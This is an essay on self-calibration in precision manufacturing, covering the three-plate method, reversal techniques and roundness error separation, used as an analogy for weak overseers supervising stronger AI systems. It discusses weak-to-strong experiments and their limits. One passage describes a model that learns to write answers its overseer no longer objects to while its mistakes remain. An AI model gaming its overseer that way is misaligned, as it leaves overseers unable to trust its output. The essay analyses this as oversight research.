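# Checking Beyond the Checker's Own Accuracy: Precision Manufacturing and the Supervision of Stronger AI Systems

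## Accuracy, checking and the weak overseer

Precision manufacturing produces parts whose dimensions must be accurate to within a small, stated error, often a few thousandths of a millimetre. Machine tools such as lathes and milling machines do most of the cutting, and they usually pass their own faults on to the parts, so a lathe with a bent guide cuts a bent profile. Eighteenth-century workshops had to build the first accurate machine tools without any accurate machine tools to build them with, which Hackaday's *The Precision Upon Which Civilizations Are Built* (2018) calls a chicken-and-egg problem.

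Copying does not solve the problem. Suppose a carpenter marks out a new ruler from one that is 0.2 mm too long, and the marking can be off by up to 0.1 mm either way. The new ruler will be between 0.1 and 0.3 mm too long. A copy of that copy could be anywhere from exactly right to 0.4 mm too long. A copy will sometimes be more accurate than its original by luck, but the carpenter can't tell when this has happened, and the range of possible error widens with each copy. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012; metrology is the science of measurement) treats this as a general rule. Uncertainty necessarily grows along a chain of calibrations, in which each instrument takes its values from the one before.

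Yet people have made accurate tools using crude ones. Machinists learned to find the faults in imperfect objects by comparing them with one another. In the best-known procedure, they start with three rough metal plates and make all three flat by comparing them in pairs and correcting them. Evans, Hocken and Estler (1996), in *Self-Calibration*, surveyed a family of techniques for measuring parts accurately "without reference to an externally calibrated artifact".

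People who supervise AI systems face a similar problem. The overseer, the person or model that judges another system's work, may be worse at the task than the system it judges. If machinists could exceed the accuracy of their own tools, perhaps a weak overseer can exceed the limits of its own judgement. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the machinists achieved, which a few terms from metrology help to describe precisely.

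### Accuracy, repeatability and resolution

Accuracy is how close a measurement is to the true value. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree when the instrument, operator and conditions stay the same. Resolution is the smallest change in the thing measured that noticeably changes the reading.

An instrument can have good resolution and repeatability but poor accuracy. Suppose a steel block's true length is 50.000 mm. Gauge A responds to changes as small as 0.001 mm, and three measurements give 50.012, 50.013 and 50.012. Gauge B responds only to changes of at least 0.01 mm and gives 49.99, 50.01 and 50.00. Gauge A has ten times the resolution and far better repeatability, but Gauge B is more accurate, because its readings are off by at most 0.01 mm while Gauge A's are all at least 0.012 mm too long. Averaging helps only Gauge B, whose errors are random and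 tend to cancel. Gauge A's error is systematic, meaning it stays about the same from one reading to the next, so a thousand more readings would still average about 50.012.

The owner of Gauge A can discover its repeatability on her own by measuring twice, but that won't reveal the 0.012 mm offset. The example stipulated the true length, but nobody in a workshop can do that, and JCGM regards the true value of a quantity as unknowable in practice. Similarly, an overseer who asks a model the same question ten times and gets the same answer each time has learned something about the model's repeatability but nothing yet about its accuracy.

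Resolution sets a different kind of limit. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) point out in *Metrology for AI* that a metre stick cannot show whether one sheet of paper is thicker than another. They argue that AI researchers routinely make a similar mistake with benchmarks, the standard test sets used to rank systems, by declaring one system better than another without reporting whether the benchmark can resolve the difference between them. One benchmark consists of 353 pairs of words, which 13 to 16 people rated for similarity. Each pair's average rating serves as the standard for every system tested.

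### References and comparators

Those averaged ratings act as a reference, which is an object or answer that people take as correct and measure others against. A comparator, by contrast, detects the difference between two things and does not require the true value of either.

NIST, the US national measurement institute, works through an example in its *Gage Block Handbook* (1995). Gauge blocks are small blocks, usually of steel or carbide, with two flat parallel faces, and workshops use them as standards of length. Let Z be the length at which the comparator's scale shows zero. Nobody needs to know Z. If the scale shows *x* on the unknown block and *r* on the reference block, then

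unknown = Z + *x*  and  reference = Z + *r*,

and subtracting one from the other gives

unknown = reference + (*x* − *r*).

Z has dropped out. In the handbook's example, the steel reference is 50.00060 mm long, and the comparator reads 1.06 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on the reference and 1.25 on a block of tungsten carbide. The difference of 0.19 micrometres puts the carbide block at 50.00079 mm. This needs two small corrections because the materials differ. The blocks are 0.4 °C above the standard temperature and steel expands more than carbide, which adds 0.11 micrometres. The comparator's tip also sinks further into steel, which subtracts 0.06. The result is 50.00084 mm. Neither correction would be necessary if both blocks were steel, so blocks of the same material are easier to compare.

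A comparator can therefore be quite wrong about absolute length and still compare lengths very well, provided it has fine resolution and good repeatability. In this comparison, however, it cannot correct an error in the reference block. If that block were 0.50 micrometres longer than its labelled length, the result for the carbide block would be 0.50 micrometres too short, and no number of further readings on these two blocks would reveal the error. Ordinary comparison transfers accuracy from one object to another. The three-plate method is remarkable because it needs a comparator but no trusted reference.

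### Producing, measuring and certifying

"More accurate than the tools that made it" can describe three achievements that are easy to confuse. A machinist may make something more accurate than her tools. She or someone else may measure its remaining error. And someone may certify it, which means establishing that it meets a stated standard within a stated error.

A workshop can make a part more accurately than it can measure it. Suppose a machinist polishes a block to within 0.02 micrometres of its intended length, in a shop whose best instrument is accurate to 1 micrometre. The block is far more accurate than anything else in the shop, but no one there can tell it from a block that is 0.5 micrometres out, so the machinist has no grounds for relying on that accuracy.

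A block or a machine can be measured without being certified, or even improved. The carbide block in the handbook's example is 0.84 micrometres over its nominal 50 mm, which puts it outside even the loosest of the four American tolerance grades, so it would fail certification. It is still a good standard for anyone who has the calibration report and uses the measured length instead of the nominal one. When NIST calibrates a block, it reports the length and does not state which grade the block satisfies. Engineers do the same with whole machines. *Three Dimensional Metrology*, a NIST account of machines that measure parts, describes how engineers began to map a machine's errors and program in the corrections, which allowed the machine's own movements to be less accurate. The movements still had to be repeatable, because the corrections work only if the errors stay the same.

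Certification saves users from having to track each block's individual error. If a job needs a stack of five blocks accurate to 0.5 micrometres overall, a user whose blocks are each certified to within 0.05 micrometres can simply add up the nominal lengths. The certifier has to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. With a tolerance of ±0.10 micrometres and a measurement good to ±0.03, a cautious inspector passes only blocks that measure within ±0.07. In their guide to conformity assessment, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2012) describe choosing such limits as balancing the risk of accepting bad items against the risk of rejecting good ones.

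The guide also limits its procedures to cases where the item has a single measurable property with an essentially unique true value, the permitted range is explicit, and the measurement comes with a statement of its uncertainty. The length of a gauge block meets these conditions, but it is much less clear that a program's safety does.

### Judging a system that outperforms its judge

Developers currently steer AI models largely by training them to produce more of the outputs that people rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good work from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its human overseers could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or whether it was dangerous to run. The essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to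 do alignment* makes a similar argument against plans to have AI systems do safety research. If the AI is smarter than its overseers, and they do not yet know how to make an AI pursue the aims they intend, they cannot trust that its research is any good.

Systems far beyond all human experts make awkward subjects for an experiment, because the experimenters could not score the results. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, put a small model in the human's place. Weak-to-strong supervision, in general, means training or judging a more capable model with signals from a less capable one. Their version has three steps:

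1. They train a small model on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of examples. This is the weak teacher, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score serves as the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

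The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, then

PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12 / 20 = 0.6.

A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. Researchers also write the formula in terms of error, as in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026). With error rates of 40% for the teacher, 28% for the student and 20% for the ceiling, the result is again 0.6. The measure is still widely used. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in a week, and a team of AI agents then reached 0.97.

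PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how accurate the student is. A teacher at 90%, a student at 93% and a ceiling of 95% also give 0.6, though this student is wrong on 7% of questions and the earlier one on 28%. The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically shifts a score near 80% by a little over one percentage point. If teacher and ceiling are only two points apart, a shift of that size in the student's score changes the PGR by more than 0.5, so the test lacks the resolution to measure it usefully.

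A deeper limitation is that setting the ceiling and scoring the teacher and student all require correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such labels will not exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, which are the tasks the experiment is meant to stand in for. In a successful run, the weak teacher helps produce a student better than itself, but the experimenters measure the improvement using correct labels that the teacher lacks. The teacher's own labels cannot verify the improvement, because they do not show which of the student's disagreements with them are corrections and which are new mistakes.

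The same division appears when the weak model gives advice instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers to 60 competition mathematics problems, and the larger model then revised them. The small model alone solved 40% on a single attempt. The larger one improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of only two problems, although a test of instruction-following with another pair of models showed a bigger gain. Either way, an answer key established the improvement, and the critic did not need to know which answers were right. When Jin and colleagues later trained the larger model on such critiques, they kept only those that led to a correct revised answer, so the training also depended on a reference.

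### What a transfer from machining would have to show

The comparison between the workshop and AI supervision is an analogy, and each part of it needs testing. Machinists overcame the limits of their tools, but that does not show that overseers can overcome their own. A particular workshop method would carry over to AI supervision only if it met three conditions.

The overseer must be able to make the comparison. A machinist with no flat plate can still tell where two plates touch. An overseer who could never have written a proof may be able to follow one of its steps, or to notice that two answers contradict each other. But if the faults that matter are too subtle for the overseer to notice, the method cannot catch them.

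The comparison must also expose the errors in question. A ruler that is 1 mm short will match an exact copy of itself, and two models that learned the same falsehood will likewise agree on it. Advocates of a checking method therefore have to say which errors would change the result of the check and which would not.

Finally, the correction must remove the error itself. A carpenter who finds that two rulers differ can trim the longer one to match, but if the longer one was right, he has spoiled his only good ruler. Scraping a high spot off a plate removes the metal that caused the error. With an AI system, it can be hard to tell which of these has happened. A model trained on an overseer's objections may stop making the mistake, or it may learn to write answers that this overseer does not object to. In the second case the overseer is worse off, because the mistakes remain but no longer draw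 objections.

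## How three rough plates yield a flat one

A surface plate is a heavy slab with a flat top, which workshops use as their reference for flatness. To check whether a part is flat, a machinist spreads a thin layer of colour on the plate, rubs the part on it and looks at where the colour has transferred. The test is only as accurate as the plate, and whoever makes the first plate has no other plate to check it against.

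The machinist needs a third plate because two can match without being flat. If one is slightly domed and the other is hollow by the same amount, they touch all over, and the machinist can't tell them from two flat ones. A third plate exposes the error because it can't fit both the domed plate and the hollow one.

### Maudslay, Whitworth and Holtzapffel

By the late 1820s the London engineer Henry Maudslay had his men make standard plates three at a time. They rubbed each plate against the other two to wear down the high parts, then removed the remaining high points with hard steel scrapers. The trade seems to have considered the method old even then.

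Joseph Whitworth joined Maudslay's workshop in 1825 and presented a paper on the method to the British Association in Glasgow in 1840. The method now usually carries his name, though the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* describes him as "following Maudslay". An 1887 obituary, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, lists the true plane among several of his successes that others had proposed first.

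In his own account, Whitworth gives most weight to replacing grinding with scraping. The best plates of the time were machine-planed and then ground with abrasive, and in his words "They were never true." Grinding gives little control over where the metal comes off, whereas a machinist with a scraper can take metal off just the high spots that the latest comparison has shown.

The fullest early instructions are in Charles Holtzapffel's *Turning and Mechanical Manipulation*, a manual of the 1840s. Holtzapffel belonged to a London toolmaking firm that had employed Whitworth for a time.

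### Scraping the plates

The machinist first files three iron castings roughly flat, checking them with a straight-edge. She then works on them in pairs:

1. She coats one plate thinly with a marking compound, traditionally red ochre in oil.
2. She lays a second plate on it, face to face, and rubs. The colour transfers wherever the plates touch.
3. She scrapes a little metal off the coloured spots, cleans the plates and repeats until the colour spreads evenly.

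The compound is the comparator. Holtzapffel recommended working behind a paper screen to cut the glare from the metal and make the small patches of colour easier to see.

Fitting one pair of plates together doesn't show that either is flat, so the plates have to change roles. Holtzapffel calls two of them "counterparts", which the machinist fits to each other, and the third the "arbiter", which tests the result. A and B start as counterparts with C as arbiter, then A and C with B, then B and C with A. The logic is clearest for straight-edges, which need to be accurate in only one dimension. In *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates*, Holtzapffel has the worker fit B to A and then C to A, which makes C a duplicate of B. When the worker places B against C, the mismatch is twice the error they share. The worker then corrects both equally, fits A to one of them, and repeats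 the cycle.

A numerical example shows why this converges. Suppose A's middle stands 50 micrometres above its edges, and the machinist has fitted both B and C to it, so both are 50 micrometres hollow. When she places B and C together, there is a gap of 100 micrometres in the middle. A scraper can only remove metal, so she closes the gap by lowering the edges. Taking 50 micrometres off each plate would finish the job in one round, but suppose she misjudges and takes 60 off B and 40 off C. B is now domed by 10 and C hollow by 10, and they fit. She refits A to B, which makes A hollow by 10, so A and C are now the duplicates. If she misjudges by the same proportion each round, the error falls from 50 micrometres to 10, then to 2, then to 0.4.

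If the machinist makes a fraction *p* of the correction on one plate and the rest on the other, each round multiplies the error by |1 − 2*p*|. With a 60:40 split, this factor is 0.2. If she corrects only one plate of the pair, the factor is 1, and the error moves around the three plates without shrinking. This is why Holtzapffel insists on altering both "in an equal degree". He expected wooden straight-edges to need three or four repetitions. Plates take much longer, because a machinist who scrapes one spot too deep has to lower the rest of the surface to match.

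A modern version uses lapping, in which the plates wear each other down with abrasive between them. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) sets out six steps. The worker alternates which plate moves when both need correcting, but when one plate is the control, only the other moves.

Holtzapffel ends by advising the reader to put one of the three plates away and use it only to make or correct others. Copying a good plate is far less work than making three from scratch, but it brings back the problem that uncertainty grows with each successive copy.

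### What three comparisons determine

Choose a point where the plates meet, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three surfaces there, measured from a perfect plane. A bump counts as positive and a hollow as negative. Because the plates lie face to face, a bump on either one narrows the gap between them, so a comparison shows the sum of the two errors:

s_ab = *a* + *b*

s_bc = *b* + *c*

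s_ca = *c* + *a*

With only A and B there is one equation for two unknowns. Errors of +6 and −6 micrometres give a sum of zero, exactly as two flat plates would. With all three sums, adding the two that contain *a* and subtracting the one that does not leaves 2*a*, so

*a* = (s_ab + s_ca − s_bc) / 2,

and the other two follow in the same way. Suppose the comparisons give s_ab = +2, s_bc = −3 and s_ca = +7 micrometres. Then *a* = (2 + 7 + 3)/2 = +6, *b* = (2 − 3 − 7)/2 = −4 and *c* = (−3 + 7 − 2)/2 = +1. The machinist now knows the error of each plate, although she never had a flat one. A procedure of this kind, which finds the errors of the objects compared without a separately calibrated reference, is a self-proving method.

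Marking compound gives no figures, so the machinist scrapes the plates to bring all three sums towards zero instead of calculating each error. All three sums are zero only when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0. The method relies on the errors adding, so that two plates with the same dome fit badly and reveal the error. Comparing two AI models doesn't reveal a false belief they share, because they agree on it.

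The number of plates also matters, and adding more does not always improve the check. Suppose a workshop compared four plates in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. If A and C were domed by 6 micrometres and B and D were hollow by 6, all four pairs would fit. This can happen in any ring with an even number of plates, because the errors can alternate in sign. In a ring of three they cannot, so at least one pair would not fit.

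The comparisons themselves are imperfect. If each sum has an independent random error with standard deviation *r*, the variance of *a* is (*r*² + *r*² + *r*²)/4, and its standard deviation is

(√3 / 2) *r* ≈ 0.87*r*.

A comparator with *r* = 0.5 micrometres therefore gives each plate's error to about 0.43 micrometres. The formula does not include the plates' original condition, so plates that start 200 micrometres out can end up as good as plates that start 5 micrometres out, given enough scraping. The three-plate method can thus make plates more accurate than they were at the start, but the comparator still limits how accurate they can get. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, calls working in triplicate the only way to originate a true plane, and adds that the result is true "within the limits of the 'raddle' process", raddle being the red marking compound.

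Systematic errors in the comparator do more damage than random ones. Suppose the way the machinist presses on the plates makes the middle look 1 micrometre higher than it is in every comparison. She will scrape until all three pairs look perfect, which will leave each plate hollow by 0.5 micrometres. More rounds will not reveal this, because the plates already pass. She cannot detect a bad reading from the algebra either, because the three equations in three unknowns have a solution whatever the readings are. To catch a mistake, she needs an extra comparison whose result she can predict from the first three.

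### A saddle that passes

So far the argument has covered one point on each plate, assuming that the same three points meet in all three comparisons. This assumption is false for most points on a real surface.

Lay plates A and B side by side, faces up, and close one over the other like a book. A point on the right of A lands on the left of B. If *x* measures distance to the right of the centre line and *y* distance along it, the comparison shows

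f_A(*x*, *y*) + f_B(−*x*, *y*),

where f is the height of each surface. Ai and Wyant (1993), in *Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions*, use the same expression for two pieces of glass facing each other.

The right of A meets the left of B, the left of B meets the right of C, and the right of C meets the left of A. After these three comparisons, the chain is on the opposite side of A from where it started, and it takes three more to return to the first point. The points therefore form a ring of six, and because six is even, the errors can alternate between high and low around the ring. Only points on the centre line, where left and right are the same place, form a ring of three, in which the errors cannot alternate.

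Working through the signs, three plates pass every comparison of this kind if they are identical and satisfy

f(*x*, *y*) = −f(−*x*, *y*),

so that every bump on the right has an equal hollow opposite it on the left. Apart from a harmless overall tilt, these are the only shapes that pass. The simplest curved example is the saddle

f = *kxy*,

which is high at two opposite corners and low at the other two. It is an undetectable error for this procedure, meaning that it leaves every comparison unchanged.

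Three saddle-shaped plates can mate perfectly in all three pairings, as Ash shows with three square sheets of paper in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*. Ash marks the top left and bottom right corners of each sheet H for high, and the other two L for low. When any sheet is closed over any other like a book, every H lands on an L.

Rubbing the plates about does not expose them. If the upper plate slides by *u* in one direction and *v* in the other, the sum becomes

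*kxy* − *k*(*x* − *u*)(*y* − *v*) = *k*(*vx* + *uy* − *uv*).

Only a constant and terms in *x* and *y* separately remain, and together these describe a slight tilt. The upper plate tips by that amount and again touches all over. Turning a plate end for end does not help either, because *xy* stays the same when both coordinates change sign. (For straight-edges the end-for-end check does work, and Holtzapffel uses it. An edge has no second dimension in which to form a saddle.)

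Ash's remedy is to rotate one plate by 90 degrees, which changes *xy* into −*xy*. The errors then add to 2*kxy*, and high corners meet high corners. If the corners of each saddle are 6 micrometres above or below the plane, the plates now touch at two opposite corners and, when the upper plate sits level, have gaps of 24 micrometres at the other two. Marking compound would make this obvious. Weinhoffer's six steps do not include a turn, so a reader who followed them literally would have no protection against a saddle.

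### A fourfold surface that survives the quarter turn

Ash went further and wrote that only planes survive the quarter turn. He had looked for a more complicated saddle that would pass and had not found one. He also had a "crude proof" that none existed, which he did not write down. In fact there is one:

f = *kxy*(*x*² − *y*²).

It has four high regions and four low ones, alternating round the plate. The algebra is short:

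- **Closing the book** changes *x* to −*x*. The factor *xy* changes sign and *x*² − *y*² does not, so f becomes −f and the plates mate.
- **A quarter turn** replaces *x* with −*y* and *y* with *x*. Both factors change sign and the two changes cancel, so f is unchanged and the plates still mate.
- **An eighth turn** (45 degrees) replaces *x* with (*x* − *y*)/√2 and *y* with (*x* + *y*)/√2. Then *xy* becomes (*x*² − *y*²)/2, and *x*² − *y*² becomes −2*xy*. The product is −*xy*(*x*² − *y*²), so f changes sign, the errors add to 2f and the plates no longer fit.

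With *k* = 1, the height at the point (2, 1) is 2 × 3 = 6. Its mirror image (−2, 1) has height −6, so the two cancel when the plates meet face to face. A quarter turn carries (2, 1) to (−1, 2), where the height is again (−2) × (−3) = 6.

Ash's paper test can show the same thing if each side of the sheet has two marks, each about a fifth of the way in from a corner, with H and L alternating around all eight. Every H still lands on an L after a quarter turn. His original sheets could not have revealed this shape because he marked only the corners, where its height is zero.

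Ash's rule works better in a workshop than this counterexample suggests, because machinists slide the plates while they rub them. Sliding leaves a saddle in full contact, but on a round plate with the fourfold error, a slide of one-twentieth of the diameter produces a mismatch about 40% as high as the error. If sliding produces nothing worse than a tilt, the surface must have the same curvature everywhere, which leaves only gentle domes, bowls, troughs and saddles. The three unturned comparisons rule out all of these except *kxy*, and a quarter turn rules out *kxy*. Closing the book, sliding in every direction and making a quarter turn are therefore together enough to establish flatness, provided the comparator can resolve the mismatches. If the fourfold error is 1 micrometre high, a slide of one-twentieth of the diameter produces a mismatch of only about 0.4 micrometres, which a film of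 marking compound may well hide.

### Measuring glass flats with light

Opticians run the same test without touching the surfaces. They set two glass flats face to face in an interferometer, an instrument that uses interference between light waves to measure how the gap varies from place to place. This gives numbers for the sums, so they can solve for the errors directly. But because the flats don't rub together, the test lacks the help that sliding provides.

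Sometimes it is enough to know the shape of a flat along one line across its surface. *Sub-nanometer flattening of a 45-cm long, 45-actuator x-ray deformable mirror* (2014) describes using three flats to calibrate the interferometer that measured the mirror. Three sets of readings gave the shape of each flat along a horizontal line. The resulting correction was ±5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), well above the signal expected from the mirror at its flattest, so uncorrected readings would mostly have shown the interferometer's own errors.

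For the whole surface, Ai and Wyant split each flat's shape into four parts, according to whether the part keeps or reverses its sign when *x* or *y* changes sign. They recover three parts exactly. The fourth, which reverses when either *x* or *y* changes sign, is difficult and includes the saddle and the fourfold surface. A quarter turn recovers half of this part's ripple patterns, those that repeat 2, 6, 10, ... times round the circle. An eighth turn recovers half of the remainder, starting with the fourfold pattern. A turn of 22.5 degrees would recover half of what is then left, and so on without end.

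They stopped at the eighth turn, with six measurements in all, which leaves ripples that repeat 8, 16, 24 and so on times. On a smooth surface, the resulting error is almost zero. To see how large the error could get, they simulated a flat with a narrow bump one wavelength of light high, at an angle where the method performs worst. The reconstruction showed the bump along with a false eightfold ripple of 0.11 wavelengths from peak to valley.

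With real flats, poor repeatability was a bigger problem than the missing ripples. Ai and Wyant used their solved shapes to calculate what the six measurements should have been, and found sizeable discrepancies with the actual readings. They attribute these mainly to changes in the surroundings over the long session and to changes in the surfaces as they handled and turned the flats. Because the solution needs fewer than six measurements, they could detect the poor repeatability without a reference flat. Smaller turns would have left fewer ripples undetected but lengthened the session, so past some point an extra arrangement can add more error than it removes.

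### Why only a plane may pass

Holtzapffel wrote that the third plate, once fitted, "incontestably proves" whether all three are planes. This is wrong if nobody turns the plates, because three saddle-shaped plates can also fit one another. He did tell the worker to try a straight-edge on each plate obliquely as well as along and across, which helps because a saddle is plainly curved on a diagonal. However, the straight-edge is a coarser check than the final scraping, so a slight saddle could go undetected.

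Full contact in every pairing proves that the plates are flat only if no other shape could produce it. Whether another shape could depends on which arrangements were tried, and this has to be worked out by geometry because testing the plates can't show it. For three identical plates that mate without being rotated, the possibilities narrow as follows.

| Further comparisons the plates pass | Curved shapes still possible |
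|---|---|
| None | Any surface whose left side reverses its right |
| Half turn | Saddle, fourfold surface and finer ripples |
| Quarter turn | Fourfold surface and ripples that repeat every 90 degrees |
| Quarter and eighth turns | Ripples that repeat every 45 degrees |
| Quarter turn, and sliding in every direction | None |

A machinist could repeat the three unturned comparisons a thousand times, with a far finer comparator, and three saddles would still pass every time. Rotating one plate a quarter turn against another would reveal their curvature.

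The table also assumes that each plate keeps its shape from one comparison to the next. Plates bend under their own weight, and they bend differently if the supports move. Whitworth rested the plate on three points so that it would always sit on the same places, however uneven the bench. Holtzapffel thought this much better than using four feet. The plate Whitworth exhibited in Glasgow stood on three bearing faces, according to the text accompanying the Royal Society's *Hexagonal surface plate*.

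Large glass flats have the same problem, and supporting them consistently does not remove it, because all three may sag in the same way. When a flat is turned in a fixed mount, the sag does not turn with it, which breaks the assumption behind the rotation tests. In *Three-flat tests including mounting-induced deformations*, Griesmann, Wang and Soons (2007) made use of this by solving for the flats twice, once using mirror symmetry and once using rotation. They showed that when all three flats deform identically, comparing the two solutions reveals the part of the bending that is the same on the left and the right.

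## Reversing a measurement to separate its error

The three-plate method needs three objects, but a builder can find the error of a spirit level using only the level and a shelf. She takes a reading, turns the level end for end on the same spot and takes another.

Let *t* be the true tilt of the shelf and *e* the level's own error, which arises because the glass vial sits slightly askew in its frame. One end of the level has an arrow on it, and a reading is positive when the bubble sits towards the arrow. The first reading is

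r₁ = *t* + *e*.

Turning the level puts the arrow at the other end of the shelf, so the tilt now moves the bubble away from the arrow. The vial is still askew by the same amount in the same direction relative to the arrow, so the second reading is

r₂ = −*t* + *e*.

The level's error, *e*, is half the sum of the readings, and the shelf's true tilt, *t*, is half their difference, (r₁ − r₂)/2. If the readings are +0.7 and −0.3 mm per metre, the error is 0.2 and the tilt is 0.5. The two readings also calibrate the level, since the builder can now adjust the vial by 0.2 or subtract 0.2 from every later reading.

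This is a reversal, which means repeating a measurement in an arrangement where either the error or the quantity sought changes sign, but not both. In the level's readings, the tilt changes sign. If the builder instead recorded which end of the shelf was high, the error would change sign while the tilt kept its own. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Reversal techniques in measurement* (2014) describes reversal in this second way, and the arithmetic is the same.

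If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation *r*, both results have a standard deviation of *r*/√2, or about 0.71*r*, regardless of the size of *e*. A badly adjusted level can therefore measure tilt as accurately as a well-adjusted one if it is equally repeatable and the bubble stays on the scale.

### Squares and straight-edges

Machinists use reversal to test whether two movements of a machine tool are at right angles. They align the base of a square with the horizontal movement, then use the vertical movement to run a dial indicator, a gauge with a spring-loaded tip, up the square's vertical edge. If the reading drifts, either the vertical movement or the square is leaning. They then rotate the square 180 degrees about the vertical, which reverses any lean in its edge, and turn the indicator around to touch the same edge again.

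Suppose the reading drifts by 10 micrometres in the first arrangement and 6 in the second, counted in the same direction across the machine. The average, 8, is the lean of the machine's movement, and half the difference, 2, is the lean of the square.

A speck of debris under the square also tilts it, and Cutting Tool Engineering shows that reversal removes this tilt too. This works only if the debris sticks to the square and turns with it. If the debris stays on the table and the reversed square no longer rests on it, the square tilts in only one of the two readings, and half of the tilt remains in the average.

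The same method can measure the error at every point along a straight-edge. An indicator rides along a machine's slideway with its tip against the straight-edge. Let S(*x*) be the straight-edge's departure from a straight line at distance *x*, and M(*x*) the slideway's. For the second run, the machinist rolls the straight-edge half a turn about its long axis and moves the indicator to the other side of it. A bump on the straight-edge pushes the tip in just as before. But wherever the slideway carried the indicator towards the straight-edge, it now carries it away. Hale (1999), in *Principles and Techniques for Designing Precision Machines*, writes the two runs as

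I₁(*x*) = S(*x*) + M(*x*)  and  I₂(*x*) = S(*x*) − M(*x*).

If the indicator shows +5 micrometres at one position in the first run and −1 at the same position in the second, the straight-edge is out by 2 micrometres there and the slideway by 3.

Nobody can set the straight-edge exactly parallel to the slideway, so each run also contains a slope and an offset. *Straightness Measurement*, lecture notes from Seoul National University, removes these by subtracting a best-fit line from each run. This leaves how far each object departs from straight, but no information about the angle between them.

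### What a reversal can separate

Evans and colleagues ended their survey by trying to identify what such methods have in common, hoping to inspire new ones. Hale, who recommends the survey, gives a similar account of reversals. Each reversal uses at least two comparisons, and between them someone turns one component so that its error changes sign. The axis of the turn "effectively becomes a perfect artifact", so symmetry replaces a reference object. Small misalignments usually matter little, because the indicator responds mainly to movement in one direction. But the machine and the indicator must be repeatable, and the object must keep its shape when turned.

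The machinist needs an indicator with a calibrated scale only if she wants to know how large the error is. To reduce the error to zero, she only needs an indicator that shows whether any remains. Evans and colleagues call this a null test. Scraping plates until the colour spreads evenly is an example.

Reversal separates an error from the quantity sought only if turning the object affects the two differently. If both change sign, the second reading is the first with its sign changed, and if neither does, it repeats the first. In either case, the second reading doesn't help the machinist tell how much of the first is error, however good her indicator is.

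Gravity can cause this problem. Suppose a machinist measures a straight-edge from above, rolls it over, and measures it from below. As with a glass flat, the sag does not turn with the object, so it behaves like an error in the slideway. If the straight-edge is out by 2 micrometres at some point, the slideway by 3, and the sag adds 1 to the first reading, the readings are +6 and −2. The calculation gives the correct 2 for the straight-edge but 4 instead of 3 for the slideway. Hale advises arranging the test so that the sag is in a direction the indicator doesn't detect.

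The shape of the object also matters. *A self-calibration scheme for two-dimensional free-form probing measurement* explains why the usual methods work on circles, straight surfaces and regular grids. If a machine probes a round part at 12 evenly spaced points, the part's error and the machine's error at each point make 24 unknowns. Turning the part by 30 degrees returns the probe to the same 12 machine positions, which gives more readings but no new unknowns. Turning an irregular part sends the probe to new positions, each with its own unknown machine error. The paper handles these extra unknowns by assuming that the machine moves as a rigid body, which limits how its errors can vary from place to place, so the result depends on that assumption as well as on the readings.

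### Roundness and the patterns that turning hides

To test roundness, an instrument carries a sensor around a part and records small changes in radius. The spindle that carries the sensor wobbles slightly, in nearly the same way on every turn, so each record contains the part's error plus the spindle's.

A full reversal, which Hale credits to Donaldson (1972), can separate the spindle's error from the part's. The operator gives the part half a turn and moves the sensor to the opposite side of the spindle, which changes the sign of the spindle's error but not the part's. Moving the sensor can be awkward, so operators often leave it in place and turn only the part, taking a record at each of N equally spaced positions. At any spindle angle, the spindle's error is the same in all N records, but a different point on the part is under the sensor each time. Averaging the records therefore cancels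 most of the part's error and leaves the spindle's.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Multiposition Form Error Metrology*, Estler, Evans and Shao (1997) showed that the only part errors that fail to cancel are those that repeat N, 2N, 3N and so on times per revolution, where N is the number of equally spaced positions measured. With N = 3, the operator turns the part by 120 degrees each time. A slightly oval part has two bulges, and its error follows cos 2θ, where θ is the angle round the part. At a point where the first record shows 1, the other two show −½ each, so the average is zero. With three bulges, the error follows cos 3θ. All three records then show 1, and so does their average, because each turn puts a bulge where its neighbour was.

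Suppose the part has three bulges 2 micrometres high and the spindle has a matching threefold wobble of 1 micrometre. The operator will conclude that the part is round and that the spindle wobbles by 3 micrometres. *Theoretical analysis of harmonic suppression in multi-step error separation technique* describes the two errors as mixing one to one. The operator can measure their total very precisely, but repeating the measurement at the same three positions will never show how much comes from the part and how much from the spindle. Using more positions reduces random error in proportion to 1/√N and leaves only finer ripples hidden.

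Hale describes a case where the inspection misses even more. A lathe cuts a flat face on a part, and then, with the part still in place, an indicator on the tool holder traces a circle on that face. The spindle's repeatable wobble shaped the face during cutting, and the same wobble now cancels that shape, so the face appears perfectly flat. Turning the part relative to the spindle reveals the error, except for any pattern that repeats in step with the turns.

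Unevenly spaced positions avoid the problem. Cox and Lazzari (2004), in *Modelling and Uncertainty for High-Accuracy Roundness Measurement*, give a formula for how well *q* positions measure a pattern that repeats *k* times per turn. Draw an arrow of length 1 for each position, pointing at *k* times that position's angle, and add the arrows end to end. If the total has length μ, the variance of the result is proportional to

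*q* / (*q*² − μ²).

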